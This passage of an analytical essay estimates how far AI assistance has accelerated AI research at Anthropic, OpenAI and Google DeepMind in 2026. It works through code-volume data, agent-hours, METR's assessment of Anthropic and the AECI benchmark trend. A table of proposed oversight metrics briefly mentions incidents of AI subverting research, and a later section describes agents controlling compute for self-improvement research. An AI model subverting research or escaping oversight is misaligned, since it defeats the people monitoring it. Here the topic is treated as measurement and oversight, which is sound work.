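If σ is 1, researchers' output would have more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Alternatively, much of the new code may have been worth less per line than the old. Anthropic's warning supports the second explanation, but the informal staff reports of a 12x speed-up fit the first better.

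#### How much of the code counts

The 8x figure also needs adjusting, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing 8x by a rough central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4x.

Kwa's note gives a reason to think the problem is limited. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5x, so the later rise to 8x can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordier AI code. That holds only if AI's code didn't get wordier in the meantime. Kwa concedes that it might have, because people who no longer have time to read their code are less likely to notice padding.

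Some of the code may also work well but contribute little. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa tested a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. The correction for wordiness lowers it further, to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Even that version assumes people divide their time in whatever way best advances research, but they may write more code simply because it has become fun.

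Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, suspects that the corrections are large. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the rest has very little value, the useful increase is around 2.7x. Kwa's estimate also depends heavily on β, which the note never varies. The following table applies the simplest model to different values of both:

| Time spent coding before AI | All 8x is useful | Useful increase is 4x | Useful increase is 2.7x |
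|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.0x | 1.6x |
| 70% | 4.3x | 2.6x | 2.0x |

The conclusion that uplift exceeds 2x is therefore much less secure than its stability under different values of σ suggests. It fails if researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, or if they spent half their time coding and only half of the increase is useful. The figure is also an average over everyone at Anthropic who had added code in the previous year, including people who build products. If the people who build products account for most of the increase, researchers gained less than the average.

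On the other hand, the model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83x figure would rise to 3.2x.

#### What this implies for progress

Under Greenblatt's rule, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x uplift gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7x, and 2.83x uplift gives about 1.8x. Kwa calls the 1.8x figure an overall speed-up in research and development, and calculates that a doubling requires 3.5x uplift. In Greenblatt's terms, though, 3.5x uplift doubles only algorithmic progress, and doubling overall progress, which is what Anthropic's safety threshold refers to, requires 5.3x.

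Anthropic's public position in August 2026 was compatible with these numbers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its Risk Report that month that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

### Which tasks Claude completes

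Counting finished tasks avoids some of the problems with counting lines. Anthropic had a copy of Claude judge whether its coding agent clearly succeeded in each session without correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In one such case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

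Incidents like this matter for the multiplier because a crashed job holds up research even when the lab has plenty of chips. The 76% rate is harder to use because people choose which problems to give Claude. The rate could rise because the model improved or because people learned which problems suit it. If people respond to better models by handing over harder problems, the rate understates the improvement. A Claude judge may also miss mistakes that Claude tends to make.

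Anthropic tests each new Claude model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Like the 69.61x mentioned earlier, these multiples describe the training program and depend heavily on the starting code. They also exaggerate the gap between Claude and people. A 4x speedup takes two doublings and a 52x speedup takes 5.7, so Claude achieved nearly three times as many doublings as a person does in a working day, even though 52x is 13 times 4x. That is still a large lead, especially if later doublings are harder to find.

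### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran and found that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of runtime. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours, added up across agents that often run at the same time, including those started by other agents. That is about one agent running day and night for each person at work. But the amount of work done in an hour of runtime varies. A slow agent takes more hours than a fast one to do the same job, and an agent that fails may run longer than one that succeeds.

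If an hour of agent time were worth as much as an hour of a colleague's time, OpenAI would in effect have 4.1 times its human workforce. With the exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 that Greenblatt and Lifland assume for larger staffs, this would be worth about the same as everyone working 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast, which Greenblatt's rule would convert to a multiplier of 1.3x to 1.7x. This isn't an estimate for OpenAI, because an agent-hour could be worth much more or much less than that. But even a generous reading of the 3.1 figure gives a multiplier well below 3.

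Use is also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and infrastructure staff.)

The number of experiments per active experimenter is a more direct measure of research progress than agent hours. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, and it rose along with use of the company's coding agent, Codex. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. If compute tripled and each person ran three times as many experiments of the same size, the extra chips alone could explain the increase. If compute only doubled while experiments per person tripled, AI might have helped people get more from each chip, or they might have run smaller experiments.

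One event suggests that chips were in short supply. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips. Those uses may have been less valuable, and labs had waiting lists for compute before agents existed. Still, a lab with work waiting for chips gains less from writing its experiment code faster.

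OpenAI's staff also ask each other for help less often. Posts fell in one of the main channels where researchers seek technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Several teams noticed fewer people coming to their office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. This is useful evidence because an increase in low-value work wouldn't easily explain it. Asking for help less often saves time for the experts as well as for the people who would have asked. But OpenAI doesn't say how much time such questions used to take, so the effect on research speed could be small.

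#### An outside check on OpenAI's code

Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to the public code for Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, the daily total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure covers only 101 days, but the share was still about 1% in late 2025, so most of the rise came within six months.

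Because of substitution, Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved. Yet about three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, or 1.5 times an ordinary eight-hour day. This is far below Anthropic's 8x, but the contributors may have done other work outside this project on the same days. The judges' estimates were also imprecise. For the typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Codex is also a product, so its engineers' work may not resemble research.

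### Where agents help in the research cycle

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of research tasks. Epoch AI created it because O*NET, the standard American catalogue of jobs, describes computer research too broadly for tracking automation. The taxonomy has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating them.

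Every category of output grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Most of the growth was in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call implementation, such as coding, technical help and monitoring runs. If most of the benefit also came from implementation, OpenAI's gains should resemble those from faster engineering more than those from better research taste.

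OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and tokens are a poor measure of influence on decisions. A recommendation to cancel a training run takes one sentence, but if a researcher follows it, it could affect the lab's progress more than a data-processing program that takes tens of thousands of tokens. An agent that analyzes an experiment can also steer the next one without producing any text that counts as planning. People, too, may devote only a small part of their output to high-level planning. Agents could therefore have almost no say in research priorities, or a considerable one, even if planning makes up a minimal share of their tokens. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence of agents' influence than the token count.

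Epoch AI's taxonomy also rates how far AI has taken over each task. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, through 3, where it does large parts of the task under close direction, to 5, where it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI assigned the first ratings by judgment and acknowledges that they are subjective. The ratings could still capture influence that token counts miss, such as when an agent writes little about research priorities but its suggestions are usually followed. The list of tasks may become outdated, though, if AI systems do research in ways that don't resemble human work.

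#### How much human help the agents need

OpenAI also estimated how long each task would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several task lengths, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

The effect on productivity depends on how long those interventions took. If a person spends half an hour directing and checking an agent on a task that would take them six hours alone, they put in a twelfth of the time, but if they spend three hours, they put in half. A count of interventions doesn't show this difference, and it leaves out the time people spent on tasks that failed.

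OpenAI's success rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 76%. Anthropic counted a session as successful only if the agent needed no correction, whereas OpenAI's successes include tasks where people intervened. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are common in research, so the remaining tasks were probably easier to judge than typical research, and perhaps easier to do.

### Records that would narrow the estimate

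Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They did not design these to estimate the progress multiplier, but several would help:

| Proposed metric | What it could contribute to an estimate of the multiplier |
|---|---|
| Compute efficiency improvements | The pace of algorithmic progress, whatever its cause |
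| Distribution of compute use | Growth in experiment compute |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Growth in human labor |
| Capital share of research spending | A clue to the labor exponent |
| Researcher time allocation | The share of time spent coding, and where time goes once AI codes |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | The speed-up on fixed tasks |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported gains for each kind of task |
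| AI's scores on research tasks | Which tasks AI might speed up next |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences research direction |
| Defects in AI-generated work | How far to discount the volume of AI output |
| AI permission lists | Very little, since permission to act isn't a speed-up |
| Misalignment tests, tests of oversight, and incidents of AI subverting research | Very little, since these concern safety |

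Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the quantity of interest, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement AI caused. Estimating that would also require knowing how fast the lab's staff and experiment compute had grown, which the next two metrics in the table would show. A breakdown of compute use would also provide data to replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption about research compute.

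Time records would be particularly useful for interpreting Anthropic's code figures. Kwa's model requires an estimate of how much time researchers spent coding before AI. The share of time they spend coding now would also indicate σ. If they produce 45 times as much code as before, that share would be about 4% if σ is 0.5, 50% if it is 1, and 96% if it is 2. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could log what researchers do on their screens, although this would raise privacy concerns and miss the thinking people do away from them.

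Some of the most informative records are also the most sensitive. A breakdown of a lab's compute would reveal its resources and priorities to competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public. Companies might define their categories differently, or understate automation because they fear regulation. Outside organizations could run some of the surveys and check some of the figures.

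Even good records may give little warning of a speedup. If AI automated every task except one that only people could do, most of these metrics would show extensive automation while progress barely sped up. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically but change the metrics only slightly. Many of these metrics also register automation only after it has happened. According to TecStudio, Anthropic admitted in its November filing that it had previously failed to notice significant accelerations until they had already occurred.

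## The measured acceleration at Anthropic and how much of it AI caused

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to assess whether its progress had accelerated. In an assessment published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. These figures imply a progress multiplier of roughly 2, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind them.

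### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR had unusually broad access. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz lists data on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which it practices tasks and is scored on them). METR also saw the compute used for each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-ups, and forecasts for a future model. It worked from these records and about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

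Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates are what anyone calculating the progress multiplier most needs. Without them, outsiders have to work backwards from benchmark scores.

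METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The check might also have ruled out a shift of chips from safety research to capabilities research, which would speed up capabilities without any help from AI.

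Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to determine by how much.

### How AECI yields a rate of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks because a single benchmark stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability, using the values that best fit the actual scores. Harder benchmarks can then distinguish the newest models when easier ones no longer do. Anthropic's version, AECI, uses both public benchmarks and the company's internal ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

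The rate of progress is the slope, in points per year, of a straight line fitted to models' scores plotted against their dates. The acceleration is the later period's slope divided by the earlier period's. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR used the day each became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

The later slope in METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the old rate, so the old rate was about 15 points a year. Suppose each point takes about 15% more effective compute, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues used for Epoch AI's index. Then effective compute grew about 8-fold a year at the old rate and about 58-fold a year at the later one. Those are about three and nearly six doublings a year, so "twice as fast" means twice as many doublings a year.

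METR gives several estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis, since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment, October 2026 | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and, more importantly, how to model task difficulty. For example, if a new model raises a benchmark score from 90% to 95%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the rest. Changing assumptions of this kind gives estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

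METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, in which case 1.9x is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other companies' scores would then overstate what their models can do, and the trend in Anthropic's own models might be more reliable.

The overall judgment of about 2x also draws on evidence other than AECI, most of which Anthropic redacted. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with it. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) say Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

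### The Mythos Preview jump

People had argued since April about whether Anthropic was speeding up. Its AECI scores had risen in a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above it. The size of the acceleration depended on where one placed the bend:

| Start of the faster trend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
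| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

The 4.28x figure covers only two months, so it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay from spring 2026, reads the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That 8-point gain would have taken about six months at the old pace.

AI assistance probably did not cause the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed all the gains it could identify to human research, although it kept the details secret. The AI models available to those researchers were from an earlier, less capable generation.

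A bigger training run may also have contributed. Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus, according to leaked information, and Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had used about 10^27 FLOP to train it. According to the essay, that amount is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict, though it could still have been a large step for Anthropic.

A reader commenting on the same essay argued that AECI probably rises with the logarithm of model size as well as with time. If so, a company that delayed training its largest model would get a one-time gain when it did train it, then return to the old slope.

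A one-time gain and a lasting increase in the rate of progress look alike at first but diverge later. Suppose a company's score normally rises 15 points a year, and a larger model adds 6 points once. The score's rise then averages 1.4 times the normal pace over the first year and 1.2 times over two years, and the ratio keeps shrinking towards 1. If the yearly rise had doubled instead, the ratio would stay at 2.

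The next model seemed to support the one-time explanation. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it only 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error, whereas Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. However, nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much, even though staff had probably been using it for some time before the announcement. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's output, as the reader suggested it might have, then Mythos Preview had already helped keep the older series of models on trend.

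*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualized 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company's own growth rate had changed.

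Anthropic's August Risk Report gave the skeptics slightly more support. It described an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5 but was not another jump like Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the document, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress.

Including the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in the system card for a recent Haiku model, to 1.9x. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's findings, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the trend jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and had the same slope before and after. The newest unreleased models are too far above that trend line to fit this explanation.

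Part of the increase may still be a jump. dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that a step at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raises the ratio only to 1.69. The other models have recently risen at about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. At that rate they would soon overtake it, so dprkay suspects that they are partly catching up by learning from Mythos's output.

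These fits use few models with large margins of error, and dprkay had Claude produce the graphs. They still show that even if a pure jump is ruled out, the lasting change in pace may not be 1.9x. dprkay guesses that Anthropic was progressing about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

### From a faster pace to AI's contribution

The conclusion that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a given amount depends on four claims: the pace rose, bigger training runs don't explain the rise, AI caused most of it, and higher benchmark scores reflect real capability. METR's confidence in these claims varies, as does the amount of public evidence for them.

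#### The pace rose

The AECI trend, which includes scores for unreleased models, supports this. The main analysis and most of the alternatives give figures above 1, some only barely.

The choice of baseline is a larger concern than random error. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the acceleration look larger. If the earlier slope had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the later pace of 29 points a year would be an acceleration of 1.45x, close to METR's estimate with all developers' models included.

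A doubling in pace would have a close precedent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's public index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period starts at almost the same time, so the industry as a whole was already progressing quickly during the baseline.

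#### Bigger training runs don't explain it

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt predicted that training compute would increase substantially in 2026, mostly for pretraining, and that the increase would bring large returns. If this happened at Anthropic, the extra compute could have made its models' scores rise faster without any change in how quickly the company found better methods.

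METR examined Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. This is METR's firmest causal claim, and it had the right data to make it. Readers can't check it, though, and dprkay is unsure whether it covers the jump at Mythos Preview or only the steeper slope. If Mythos Preview used no more compute than the trend predicted, then Anthropic must have either trained Opus 4.7 with much less than predicted or found better methods for one model that it could not use for the other.

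The claim is also about training compute, while experiment compute affects algorithmic progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, an extra doubling of experiment compute, on top of its usual growth, would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. A lab could add that experiment compute without enlarging its main training runs.

#### AI caused most of it

METR's guess of about 80% applies to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

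The public evidence is thinner. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The 12x speed-up that staff reported comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The timing is some further evidence that AI contributed. A single breakthrough raises the pace for a while, but sustaining that pace takes more and more research effort as the easy ideas run out. AI assistance has grown far faster than Anthropic could plausibly have hired, so it is a natural explanation for why the faster pace has lasted.

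But Anthropic's staff don't agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and a third favors an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it isn't AI.

Hiring could have caused only part of the increase unless it was extraordinarily fast. If algorithms supply two-thirds of overall progress and the growth of training compute didn't change, a 1.9x pace requires algorithmic progress to be 2.35 times as fast. With the exponents used earlier for larger staffs, an extra doubling of research staff would make algorithmic progress only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. However, new recruits might be unusually good, and hiring could have coincided with extra experiment compute.

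AI's help with research also takes time to show up in new models. dprkay guesses that the delay is about three to six months for pretraining improvements, so Mythos Preview's help in April would appear mainly in models from summer and autumn. The faster trend in METR's analysis began the previous October, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first.

METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described early signs of this. This is consistent with the 80%, because an assistant that lets each researcher test five times as many ideas can greatly increase progress even if all the important ideas come from the researchers.

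#### Benchmark gains reflect real capability

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. It is uncertain how performance on these tasks relates to wider real-world ability, and it notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to train on, because a program can score millions of attempts. If Anthropic has put more of its effort into such tasks since 2025, AECI could rise twice as fast while the models' judgment in open-ended work improved no faster than before. Some of AECI's benchmarks are internal, so the company may also be optimizing for them. The essay on Mythos Preview mentions that the technologist Ramez Naam tried to convert the model's score to Epoch AI's public scale, which made the jump look smaller. The conversion relied on Claude and seems to contain errors, so it is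 weak evidence.

AECI may also understate progress in the skills that matter for AI research. Model 2 gained only 1.5 points on AECI, but Mowshowitz reports that it scored well above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 many general skills, because it was meant only for internal use. Kokotajlo and Lifland define progress by how good AI becomes at AI research, and by that standard Model 2 was a larger advance than its AECI score implies. Kinniment and colleagues also found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research, using METR's own tests of public models.

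### From 1.9x to a progress multiplier

If one accepts all four claims, the calculation is short. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is a gain of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of the gain, it added 0.72, so AI alone would have made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If better methods supply two-thirds of overall progress, the multiplier M must satisfy:

2/3 × M + 1/3 = 1.72

This gives M ≈ 2.1. If methods supply only half of progress, M is about 2.4. (Under Greenblatt's rule, a multiplier of 2.1 takes staff working about 3.8 times as fast, far less than the reported 12x.)

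Changing the two main inputs gives the following multipliers, with methods again supplying two-thirds of progress:

| Overall pace relative to the earlier pace | AI caused half of the gain | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| 1.9x | 1.7x | 2.1x | 2.4x |
| 3x | 2.5x | 3.4x | 4x |

The multiplier depends more on the pace than on AI's share of the acceleration. Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a pace of 1.4x would give a multiplier of only 1.6. With dprkay's slope of 1.63x and an 80% share for AI, the multiplier would be about 1.8.

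The calculation also adds the effects of the different causes, whereas better staff and better AI probably multiply each other's effects. Without AI, Anthropic would still have the gains from hiring and other non-AI causes. Suppose those causes alone would have made algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast, which corresponds to the other 20% of the gain. Progress is actually 2.35 times as fast as before, so the multiplier from AI is 2.35 ÷ 1.27, or about 1.85.

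Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. AI was already helping a little during the baseline period. If the multiplier was 1.1 then, the current one is about 2.3 instead of 2.1. More importantly, accounting for the easy ideas Anthropic has used up could raise the multiplier to 3 or more, as in the earlier calculation based on Cotra's estimate.

Some of what METR attributes to AI may not count towards the multiplier. For example, if Anthropic improves smaller models by training them on Mythos's output, AI has contributed to progress. But under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the lab without AI assistance is also allowed to do this.

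The two inputs also describe different periods. The 1.9x is an average since October 2025, while the 80% is a judgment about October 2026. If the pace rose during the year, the current pace is above 1.9x. Research also takes months to reach a finished model, so scores from October reflect how much AI helped earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's internal models were weaker.

A reasonable central estimate for Anthropic's multiplier during 2026 is therefore about 2, but the public evidence doesn't rule out a figure as low as 1.2 or well above 3.

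### Who had expected less

Greenblatt forecast only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, in line with the April estimate that Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by 1.18x. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. The essay on Mythos Preview had said the jump was probably an outlier, though progress would stay somewhat faster than before.

Anthropic's private estimates were closer to METR's result than its public statements suggested. The public Risk Report in August put the effect of AI on Anthropic's research below 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and argued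 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's assessment, and pointed out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. But Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3x, which is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

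## Evidence from other labs and from public discoveries

In October 2026, shortly before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of research and development while people remained involved, but that research as a whole had not significantly accelerated. A month later, OpenAI published a measure by which its models were improving seven times as fast as before.

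### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google tracks its models on an internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate. Such an index reflects overall progress, including the effect of bigger training runs. Gemini 4 Argon, the model the report covers, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

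A steady slope is compatible with a multiplier above 1, because ideas get harder to find. If Google's unaided pace had dropped by a quarter, a multiplier of 1.33 would have kept algorithmic progress on its old trend. A small speedup is also hard to detect. If better methods supply two-thirds of overall progress, a multiplier of 1.3 raises the overall pace by only 20%, and METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration was far wider than that. A multiplier of 2 is harder to reconcile with the index, because the unaided pace would have had to fall by about half.

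AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Like OpenAI's count of interventions, this figure doesn't show how much time people spent. If the other 12% used to take an average amount of work each and AI gave no help with the rest, the same changes would now take 12% less of people's time, a speed-up of 1.14x. If AI also halved the time people spent on the 88%, the speed-up would be 2.3x.

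Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a large jump from the 30 scored by Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google had released no proprietary model above that class for over seven months. When progress builds up inside a company and comes out all at once, it looks like an acceleration to anyone who sees only the releases.

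### Kavukcuoglu's explanation in November

In a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term means AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than Anthropic's definition of a system that builds its successor autonomously. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own.

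Sina Tech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") gives more detail from this interview and a company podcast. AI agents control part of the compute used for Gemini research and run their own experiments with it. Google expects their share to grow, but Kavukcuoglu did not say how large it is. Kavukcuoglu thought it was possible for AI to make a discovery on the scale of the switch from older networks to the Transformer, but had not yet seen it happen. Kavukcuoglu also did not know whether self-improvement would keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns.

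The article's example of AI improving AI is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. It made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%, so that operation must have taken about a twentieth of the training time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress. Saving 1% is still a lot of money for a company that spends billions on training, and a lab can collect many such gains. But only a steady stream of them would show up in a capability index.

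Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report can both be true, because AI can be a major factor in today's progress even if that progress is no faster than last year's. They also refer to slightly different periods. Google released Argon and three more Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and agents may have contributed more to the later ones.

The report and Kavukcuoglu are harder to reconcile on what caused the improvement. The report attributed Argon's score to compute and organizational investment, while Kavukcuoglu emphasized AI. Some of the investment may have gone into AI-assisted research. Sina Tech mentions reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved resources towards such research earlier in the year. But Kavukcuoglu also said that the team chose its research directions six or seven months before they produced results, and that each generation takes at least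 a year of research. Much of the work behind these models therefore dates from when AI agents were weaker.

The faster release schedule is also weak evidence of faster research. Kavukcuoglu said that the gap between Google's internal and public models was large before Argon and narrowed as the new models came out, so some of the releases reflected work already done. The October report is better evidence because it compares a trend with an earlier one. The interview contains no figures for calculating a multiplier.

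### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's evidence concerns only pretraining, in which a model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of the right token. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a whole text.

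*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from this stage, and that later techniques mostly put it to use. Pachocki wants developers to adopt the measure as a basis for common safety standards. As a first step, OpenAI released its own results, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

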